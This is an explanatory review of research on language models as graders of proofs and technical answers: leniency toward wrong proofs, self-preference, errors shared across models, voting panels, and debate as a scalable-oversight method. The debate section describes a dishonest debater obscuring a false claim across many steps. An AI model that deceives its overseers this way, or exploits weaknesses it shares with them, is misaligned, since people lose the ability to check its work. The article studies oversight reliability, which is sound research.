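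Llama's true negative rate of about 25% is similar to what Jain and colleagues found for graders of programming feedback, while GPT-5.2 Pro's is far better at 62%. Even so, about 17% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepts are failing proofs, compared with 32% of all the proofs. That is still too many for anyone who plans to build on the result. Some of these failing proofs were nearly correct. In mathematical analysis, for example, many proofs had a sound structure but one subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. A grader that accepts such a proof may have assessed most of the argument correctly.

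The study's figures for score inflation are each model's worst case across fields of mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max by up to 0.30 and Llama by up to 0.36. The Qwen and Llama maxima both occurred in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models give credit to combinatorial arguments that look rigorous. A simpler explanation is that a lenient grader inflates scores most where most proofs are wrong, and two of the five models that wrote proofs passed on only 27.3% and 9.1% of the combinatorics problems.

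Model graders could also be too strict. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts on average, and xAI's Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. The experts accepted routine calculations without every step written out, but the models often deducted points for the missing steps.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders had a negligible preference for proofs by models from their own family, with effects between −0.014 and +0.033 after accounting for the quality of each proof and the general strictness of each grader. Ma and colleagues found more mixed results on olympiad proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high out of 7 and those by OpenAI's o3 about right, while o3 scored its own proofs slightly too low. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the model, and Krumdick and colleagues' finding that graders too readily accept their own wrong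 answers may not apply to every grader of proofs.

Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only about 0.17 and 0.16, so typesetting could account for about 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second, more detailed rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts hadn't used this stricter rubric, so a grader that followed it closely should have moved noticeably away from their scores. The small change suggests that the model mostly applied its own standard.

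### Accurate averages from inaccurate grades

Studies of proof graders often report much higher correlations than 0.69. The best-known of these graders is ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Luong and colleagues had 14 public models each write proofs for 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. Experts graded all 840 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers then averaged each model's grades and compared ProofAutoGrader's averages with the experts'. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation between the averages was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems that Google developed for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it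 was 0.87.

Averages like these can correlate almost perfectly even when the individual grades are unreliable. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, and four models write 100 proofs each.

| Model | Correct proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Total accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 27 | 34 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 21 | 21 | 42 | 30 |
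| C | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 90 | 63 | 3 | 66 | 30 |

The grader ranks the four models correctly, and the correlation between the number of correct proofs and the number it accepts is exactly 1. But three verdicts in ten are wrong, and 27 of the 34 proofs it accepts from model A are incorrect.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a share $c$ of a model's proofs is correct, the share that the grader accepts is, on average,

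$$a = c \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-c)(1-\mathrm{TNR}) = (1-\mathrm{TNR}) + c\,(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1)$$

This is a straight line in $c$, and it rises whenever the grader accepts correct proofs more often than wrong ones. So any grader that beats chance would reach a correlation of 1, given enough proofs, as long as it treated every model's proofs alike. Real correlations are lower because each model writes a limited number of proofs and because graders are more lenient with some models than with others. ProofAutoGrader's high correlations are good evidence that it can rank models, but they aren't evidence that it can tell whether a particular proof is right. Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the averages are. In the example, models A and D differ by 80 correct proofs but by only 32 accepted ones.

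Luong and colleagues tested single grades separately with IMO-GradingBench, the 1,000 proofs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts 44.3% of the time. Given only the problem and the proof, each grader had to label the proof correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect, and the set contained roughly equal numbers of each. o3 was the most accurate, at 54.0%. The researchers give two reasons why these results look so much worse than the correlations: averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors in single grades, and ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and guidelines.

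ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or penalised correct proofs for taking an unusual approach. Luong and colleagues used expert grades for all their main results on proofs, and they recommend using the tool alongside human verification when an individual proof needs an accurate grade.

### Giving partial credit

A grader may be able to recognise a complete proof but not to tell how close an incomplete one came. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade two sets of olympiad solutions from 0 to 7 without a reference solution. The first set contained 90 of the model's own solutions to IMO shortlist problems. The second contained solutions by several models to the 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, with human grades from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions.

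Gemini separated complete solutions from incomplete ones fairly well, but it was too generous to weak solutions and rarely gave fewer than 3 points to one that made some progress. On the MathArena set, its grades differed from the human grades by 2.32 points on average, compared with 1.87 if it had given every solution the average grade. Its grades still correlated with the human grades at 0.67, because it usually gave better solutions higher grades.

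Gemini could recognise complete solutions in the two olympiad sets, yet a newer model accepted 38% of failing proofs in QEDBench. This is probably partly because most of the olympiad solutions were either complete or nearly worthless, while many of the QEDBench proofs were almost right. Proofs that are almost right are the hardest for a grader to reject, so graders look better on sets that contain few of them.

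To measure agreement on partial credit, one needs to count a large error as worse than a small one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average squared difference between the expert's grade and the grader's grade for the same proof, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference over all possible pairings of an expert grade with a grader's grade, whichever proofs they belong to. The result is interpreted like an ordinary kappa. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7 points, and a grader gives them 2, 2, 7 and 7. The squared differences are 4, 0, 4 and 0, which average 2. Over all 16 pairings, the average is 14.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 2/14.5, or about 0.86, even though half of the grader's grades are wrong.

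On the MathArena solutions, Gemini reached a QWK of only 0.36 without a reference solution. Mahdavi and colleagues then gathered human solutions from an online forum and had Gemini group them by approach and find the group closest to the solution being graded. With a matching reference, QWK rose to 0.42. In the full procedure, called RefGrader, Gemini also broke the reference into its main steps, divided the 7 points among them and graded the solution against that scheme. The best version reached 0.73. Running the simple grader repeatedly and averaging its grades didn't produce a consistent gain, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more computation. A likely reason for the improvement is that a model can be able to solve a problem one way but unable to tell how much work remains on another route.

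Ma and colleagues compared references with marking schemes more directly. They collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems, and five people with strong competition backgrounds graded them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them good. The table shows each grader's average error in points out of 7.

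| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference did. Adding the reference to the marking scheme clearly helped only o3. With neither, o3 over-scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points on average.

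The experts and the graders used the same marking schemes, which probably exaggerates the benefit. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its agreement with the experts fell, even when the same model had written the new scheme with the same instructions. So some of the improvement comes from dividing the points as the experts did and some from understanding the mathematics better, but the experiment doesn't show how much comes from each.

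The researchers' best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five grades from o3, which is given both a reference and a marking scheme. Its grades differed from the expert grades by 0.93 points on average. The researchers examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had missed the expert grade by two points or more. In these cases, ProofGrader gave too much credit about as often as too little. It often gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme, or used impressive machinery, even though their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as minor omissions. For instance, if a proof begins with an invalid reduction to a special case, the rest establishes only that case, but ProofGrader might deduct just a point for insufficient explanation.

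When ProofGrader gave too little credit, it had often penalised an early slip that didn't affect the proof, counted one flaw twice, or deducted marks for unexplained steps that needed no explanation. A stricter prompt might reduce how often it gives too much credit, but make it give too little more often.

ProofGrader was much better at choosing among proofs than a grader that only labelled them correct or incorrect. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded all 464 out of 7. The proofs ProofGrader chose had an average expert grade of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for the other grader's choices and 4.62 for the best proof of each problem. This makes ProofGrader useful for selecting proofs to train a model on. But an attempt graded 4 out of 7 doesn't prove the result, so even the best of 16 may need to be rejected.

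### Proofs with inserted errors

The newest of these studies, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), controls where the errors are. The researchers started with correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and matched each part of a solution to the points it earned under the marking scheme. They then picked a target grade at random and inserted errors that should lower the solution to that grade. An error in a fundamental step lost more points because later steps depended on it. Logical gaps were the most common type of error, followed by misapplied theorems and conceptual errors, and a few solutions had no error. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions.

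The experts' grades agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. The scale is demanding, and agreement is usually higher on pass-or-fail verdicts, at about 90% in the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of graded proofs.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 graders, some of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. Even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, every grader had a QWK below 0.70, the minimum for automated scoring that the researchers borrowed from educational testing. Without these documents, the best grader reached only 0.53. The table gives the average QWK over single attempts for some of the graders that had both documents.

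| Grader | QWK | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.59 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 0.23 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 3.10 |

The two experts differed by 0.62 points on average, less than half the error of the best model in the table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded much better with extended reasoning, and its QWK was only 0.23 without it. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so the smaller differences between models are weak evidence, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro may not be a worse grader than Flash.

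The marking scheme and reference solution helped less than Ma and colleagues' results might suggest. When Ospanov and colleagues took the most common grade from 16 attempts, the two documents raised the average QWK by only 0.06. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without them. These models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented arguments instead.

Inserted errors may be harder to find than the errors models make on their own. The surrounding text comes from a correct solution, so a grader gets no hint from confused writing or a hopeless approach. But a grader with the reference can compare the two texts and look for the changed passage. The test therefore measures how well graders detect isolated flaws in otherwise good proofs, and its results may not carry over exactly to proofs that models write themselves.

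Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders without changing the models, using a method called MABGrader. The model writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades and then judges how fair each one is, with more attempts spent on the grades that look most promising. Compared with taking the most common of 16 grades, this raised QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved only from 0.64 to 0.66.

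The newest models in this study date from spring 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since, so current models may score higher. But a better score with a marking scheme would only partly help someone checking new mathematics, because MABGrader needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme, and a new theorem comes with neither. The grader then has only the problem and the proof, and the best model scored 0.53 under that condition.

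## Do several models checking one another do better than one?

A panel of language models usually grades better than its average member, but it rarely beats its best member by much, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Voting can't remove a bias that most of the panel has, such as leniency towards wrong answers. Debate, in which two models defend opposite answers to a grader, has helped mainly when the debaters had information that the grader lacked.

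### What a majority vote needs

Suppose three graders each judge 80% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all three are right about an answer is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Five such graders reach 94.2% and nine reach 98.0%. In general, if $n$ is odd and each grader is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

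$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. This result is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785.

The theorem assumes that the graders err independently. Suppose instead that half of each grader's mistakes are common to all of them. Each grader is still right 80% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 10% of answers. On the other 90%, each grader is right eight times in nine. A majority of three is right on 96.6% of those, so it is right on about 87% of all answers (0.9 × 0.966). A majority of nine is right on 89.9%, and no panel of any size can pass 90%.

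The theorem also assumes that each grader is right more often than not, which can be false for wrong answers even when overall accuracy is high. The lenient grader from the example of 1,000 answers is right 89% of the time overall but accepts 75% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote among such graders accepts even more of them. The table shows the results for three such graders with independent errors, first under majority voting and then under a rule that lets any one grader reject an answer.

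| Rule | Correct answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Right verdicts | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 864 | 25 | 88.9% | 8.0% |
| Majority of three | 896 | 16 | 91.1% | 8.6% |
| Any one of three can reject | 796 | 58 | 85.4% | 5.0% |

The majority gives more correct verdicts than a single grader but catches fewer mistakes. The veto catches more than twice as many mistakes as a single grader, but it rejects 104 correct answers, compared with the single grader's 36. Which rule is better depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

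### Letting a minority reject an answer

Jain and colleagues tested both rules with their 14 graders of programming feedback, the same models that had written the feedback. They wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, so the researchers could measure how far off the estimates were for those six.

The worst single grader missed the true share of valid items by up to 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote, which needed eight "valid" verdicts out of 14, reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points. Much of that error came from verdicts that the program couldn't read, since each missing verdict made it harder to reach eight. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points. A rule that rejected an item if at least four graders called it invalid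 had a largest error of 2.8 points. Missing verdicts barely affected this rule because it counts only rejections.

The veto works because a lenient grader's rejection carries more information than its acceptance. In the example of 1,000 answers, one grader's rejection raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 10% to 41%, while its acceptance lowers that chance only to 8%. A majority vote gives the two verdicts equal weight. Leniency is common enough for this to matter beyond the example. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as graders, 60–65% of the three best graders' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

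But the veto was better at measuring a model's accuracy than at sorting good feedback from bad. Its TNR was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and its TPR was 95.5%. Out of 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, roughly the share in this study, it would let through 52 invalid items and reject 42 valid ones. Those errors nearly cancel, so the estimate of the valid share would be 93.5% when the true share is 92.5%. Someone who relied on the accepted items would still get more than two thirds of the invalid ones. The researchers also needed human labels to find out that four was the best number of votes, so the method doesn't remove the need for ground truth. (They did better again with a statistical correction based on the same labels.)

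The 14 graders' errors were far from independent. If each grader had a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 and erred independently, the four-vote veto would reject 48% of the invalid items and almost none of the valid ones, and all 14 graders would miss only about 2% of the invalid items. In fact, all 14 missed about 26% of them (29% according to a figure caption in the paper), and no voting rule could catch those.

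### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used existing records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. In the other set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

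Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

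Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key lists the wrong option, two models that both choose the right one are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions would make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, because it makes fewer real ones. This could partly explain why agreement increases with accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain agreement as high as 60% in a group that includes many weak models.

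Shared errors distort the grades when one model marks another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. A wrong answer passes whenever the grader made the same mistake, and a correct answer fails whenever the grader was wrong. As a result, each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and underestimated that of stronger ones. The overestimates tended to be larger for models from the grader's own company.

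In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias when graders judged written answers without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the grader had rated the less accurate model higher.

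To test whether this was general, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that wouldn't be high just because both models were accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, much as Cohen's kappa subtracts chance agreement. They also used the probability each model gave to every option, so that two models wouldn't count as completely different when they only narrowly favoured different options. Across nine graders and 39 other models, graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after accounting for accuracy.

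They then compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. A panel of the strongest models may therefore gain less from voting than a panel of weaker ones. They made only a preliminary attempt to explain the trend, finding that it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions and that the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

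These studies mostly measured whether models choose the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel's votes are worth when its members share errors. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

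$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of graders and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, so any number of similar models added to this panel would contribute less than half a vote in total.

The panel of nine graders was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine panel members agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

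These weren't technical questions. The correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. Technical panels may do better, but the October 2026 results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) show the same pattern on legal questions with fixed answers. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On the questions that models missed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

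Comparing a panel with its best member slightly understates the panel's value, because finding that member requires questions with known answers. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0% was an improvement for someone who would otherwise have picked a model at random. Someone who can test the models first will usually do as well by using the best one alone, at a ninth of the cost.

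### Different graders, same errors

Graders that work differently might make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM graders: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, so they don't reason in words before deciding.

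For each decision model, the researchers collected the 84 wrong verdicts in which it had been most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of material such as essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. Three LLM graders each judged all 84 cases, giving 252 verdicts per decision model. The graders repeated the Decider's wrong verdict in 218 of the 252 (86.5%) and Jev's in 242 (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. More expensive models from the same three companies had similar results.

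Again, some of these errors were matters of opinion. Among items that several people had rated, Jev got 72 confidently wrong, and the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of those. The study included one technical set, chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked against a checklist. On this set, the researchers simulated a system in which a decision model gave the first verdict and passed uncertain cases to an LLM grader. With the most favourable cutoff for "uncertain", the system was 0.4 points less accurate than the best single grader when it started with Jev, and 0.7 points more accurate when it started with the Decider. Passing on uncertain cases saves money, but it can't correct errors that the first grader makes confidently or that the second one repeats.

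Changing what each grader sees may help more than changing the model, although the evidence is thin. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model three times to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings, with different examples or a different stretch of audio each time. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were unique to it. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, slightly better than the best version but well below the roughly 94% that independent errors would have given. For technical answers, one grader could similarly get the source documents, another could solve the problem by a different method, and a third could look for a counterexample.

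### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that grades its own work is the extreme case of a grader that shares the errors of the model it grades. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own answers over others' self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better, so a grader that prefers them may be right.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two cases by using questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each of eleven models chose between its own answer and another model's, for seven other models in turn. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the strongest grader, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer in mathematics, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it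 still chose that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose it is right in 90 of 100 such pairs and always picks its own answer in those. If it also picks its own answer in 8 or 9 of the other 10, it is correct in more than 90% of the cases where it picks itself, even though it rarely picks the other answer when its own is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally better graders, but were also more likely to prefer their own answers when those were wrong.

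This still doesn't show that a model favours an answer *because* it wrote it. A model that misunderstands a problem will tend to approve of any answer with the same misunderstanding. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Where the grader's own answer was wrong, they replaced it with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the grader choose again. If the grader chooses the substitute just as often, authorship doesn't explain why it chose its own answer.

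In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% of the vote against a correct one, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers, the control. Most of its apparent self-preference was therefore a failure to identify the correct answer, and the remaining 20 points were extra support for its own answers. These figures are rough because only 20 problems qualified for this comparison. Across all 37,448 comparisons in the study, which included mathematics, code and translation, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This excess nearly disappeared in mathematics for most models but remained on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where seven of 11 models showed a significant preference for their own answers.

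Chen and colleagues found that graders made fewer of these errors when they reasoned at length before choosing, but Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped inconsistently once they applied their control, and that it increased self-preference in some Qwen models. The two studies used different kinds of reasoning, since Chen and colleagues included models trained to reason at length, while Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary models to think step by step.

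To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the verdicts of three other models, rather than known answers, as its standard of quality. That works only if those models don't share the grader's mistakes, which the results on correlated errors make doubtful.

The control matters less to someone checking technical answers than to someone studying how models behave, because the grader accepts a wrong answer whichever explanation is true. But it still affects the choice of remedy. Using a different model as the grader removes any preference a model has for its own answers, but leaves the larger part of the problem if the new grader misunderstands the same questions.

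### Having models argue

Voting uses only the graders' verdicts, so it ignores any good argument an outvoted grader may have. Debate is an attempt to use those arguments. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models take opposite sides of a question and answer each other's points, while a weaker grader, originally a person, decides who has won. Each round is meant to narrow the dispute until it depends on a point that the grader can check alone.

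The faulty proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for odd n shows how this could work. One model defends the proof, and the other attacks the step from "divisible by 4 and by 6" to "divisible by 24". The defender replies that 4 × 6 = 24. The attacker then offers the number 12, which is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The grader only has to do three small divisions, without finding the flaw itself or understanding the rest of the proof.

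An opponent is especially useful when a claim is easier to refute than to confirm. If one debater says that an equation has only one solution, the other can disprove it by naming a second. Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from computer science. A grader that can do only quick checks can settle problems in NP if one adviser supplies evidence. If two debaters play perfectly, the same grader can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. Real models don't play perfectly, so the theorem shows only what debate could achieve in principle.

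Their own simple experiment used images of handwritten digits. The grader was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random, and rose to 88.9% when two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to support rival claims about the digit.

Early tests with text gave mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) reported no benefit from debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate did help. Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The grader couldn't see the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Model graders' accuracy rose from 48% without help to 76% with debate, and people's rose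 from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the graders more accurate, presumably because the true answer is easier to defend with real quotations.

The debaters in that experiment had read something that the grader hadn't, and this seems to have been important. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks. On every type of task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also beat having the grader answer alone on reading tasks with a hidden text, but the results were mixed on tasks where the grader could see everything the debaters could, such as mathematics. Judging most technical answers is like these last tasks, since the grader can see the question and the answer and lacks ability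 rather than information.

One weakness of debate is that models ordinarily get no training in it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates and found that graders then reached the right answer more often. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive had no such benefit. The test was again a reading task with a hidden text, so it is unclear whether training would help with mathematics or code.

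The other weakness is that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. The proof requires that the argument not depend on tiny differences in how probable each step is. The result is mathematical and doesn't show that current models would debate this way.

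Some researchers also use "debate" for a looser procedure, in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that voting accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to discussion. In their mathematical model, discussion alone doesn't raise the expected chance of a correct answer, because a language model is as likely to switch away from a correct answer as to switch to one.

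Debate avoids one limit of voting because a single good objection can defeat a majority, but a debater still has to think of the objection. In the main experiments, the researchers knew that one of the two answers was correct and usually assigned a debater to defend it. With a new technical question, both candidate answers may be wrong, and two models that share a misconception may never point out the error.

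## How accurate are human experts as graders?

Experts probably get about one verdict in twenty wrong when they grade competition proofs in their own field with clear instructions and, often, an official solution. Raters do much worse when they have only a few minutes, when the question is outside their specialty, or when training has made a model's wrong answers more convincing. A language model that points out possible errors can help raters, but they tend to adopt its suggestions, and some may secretly have a chatbot do the grading.

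### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs in four weeks. Six language models wrote the proofs, for 1,010 problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). About 84% of the problems were at high-school level, and the rest came from undergraduate competitions. The judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. The researchers approached each judge personally and gave undergraduate problems only to those qualified to grade them.

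Each judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. The judge marked the proof correct or incorrect, wrote a short justification, and could comment on particular sentences. Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs.

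Under the instructions, a proof passed if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points in a competition, so a small slip in a calculation or a missing easy case didn't matter. It failed if it called a non-obvious step trivial, left out a long calculation, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that the judge couldn't quickly find online. Four judges tried out the instructions on about 300 proofs, and the researchers revised the parts the judges had found ambiguous.

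Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs in the collection and agreed on 90.4% of those they graded. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so better instructions would not have prevented them.

### From agreement to accuracy

When one judge passes a proof and another fails it, exactly one of them is wrong. The judges disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs, so the average judge was wrong on at least 4.8%. The full error rate also includes the proofs that both judges got wrong, which a comparison of their verdicts can't reveal:

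$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{share of disagreements}}{2} + \text{share that both got wrong}$$

Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that judges err independently. If each judge is wrong with probability $p$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their 90.4% agreement rate then gives $0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$, so $p$ is about 5%. Under this assumption, both judges are wrong on only about one proof in 400. But some errors are hard for anyone to spot. If both judges were wrong on 3% of the proofs, each would have an error rate of 7.8%, and they would still agree on 90.4%. The true error rate is therefore more likely to be above 5% than below it.

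Even a 5% error rate can be a problem when most proofs are wrong. The best model correctly proved only 18% of the problems from the IMO shortlist. Out of 1,000 such proofs, a judge who misjudges 5% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 171 correct proofs and 41 wrong ones, so almost a fifth of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If a second judge also had to accept each proof, and the two judges' errors were independent, 162 correct proofs and only 2 wrong ones would remain.

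Dekoninck and colleagues also compared LLM graders with the judges' verdicts on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5, which came out after the judges had finished, matched their verdicts on 89.3% of the proofs, and on 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority verdict was used. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 85.4% with a single attempt per proof. GPT-4.1 matched 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have matched by rejecting every proof. They conclude that the best models grade as well as people.

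That conclusion is reasonable for this material. A judge's 90.4% and GPT-5's 89.3% are comparable because both measure agreement with another person's verdict. If 5% of the judges' verdicts are wrong and GPT-5's errors are unrelated to theirs, GPT-5 is right about 94% of the time and a judge about 95%. The margins of error, around three percentage points, are larger than the gap.

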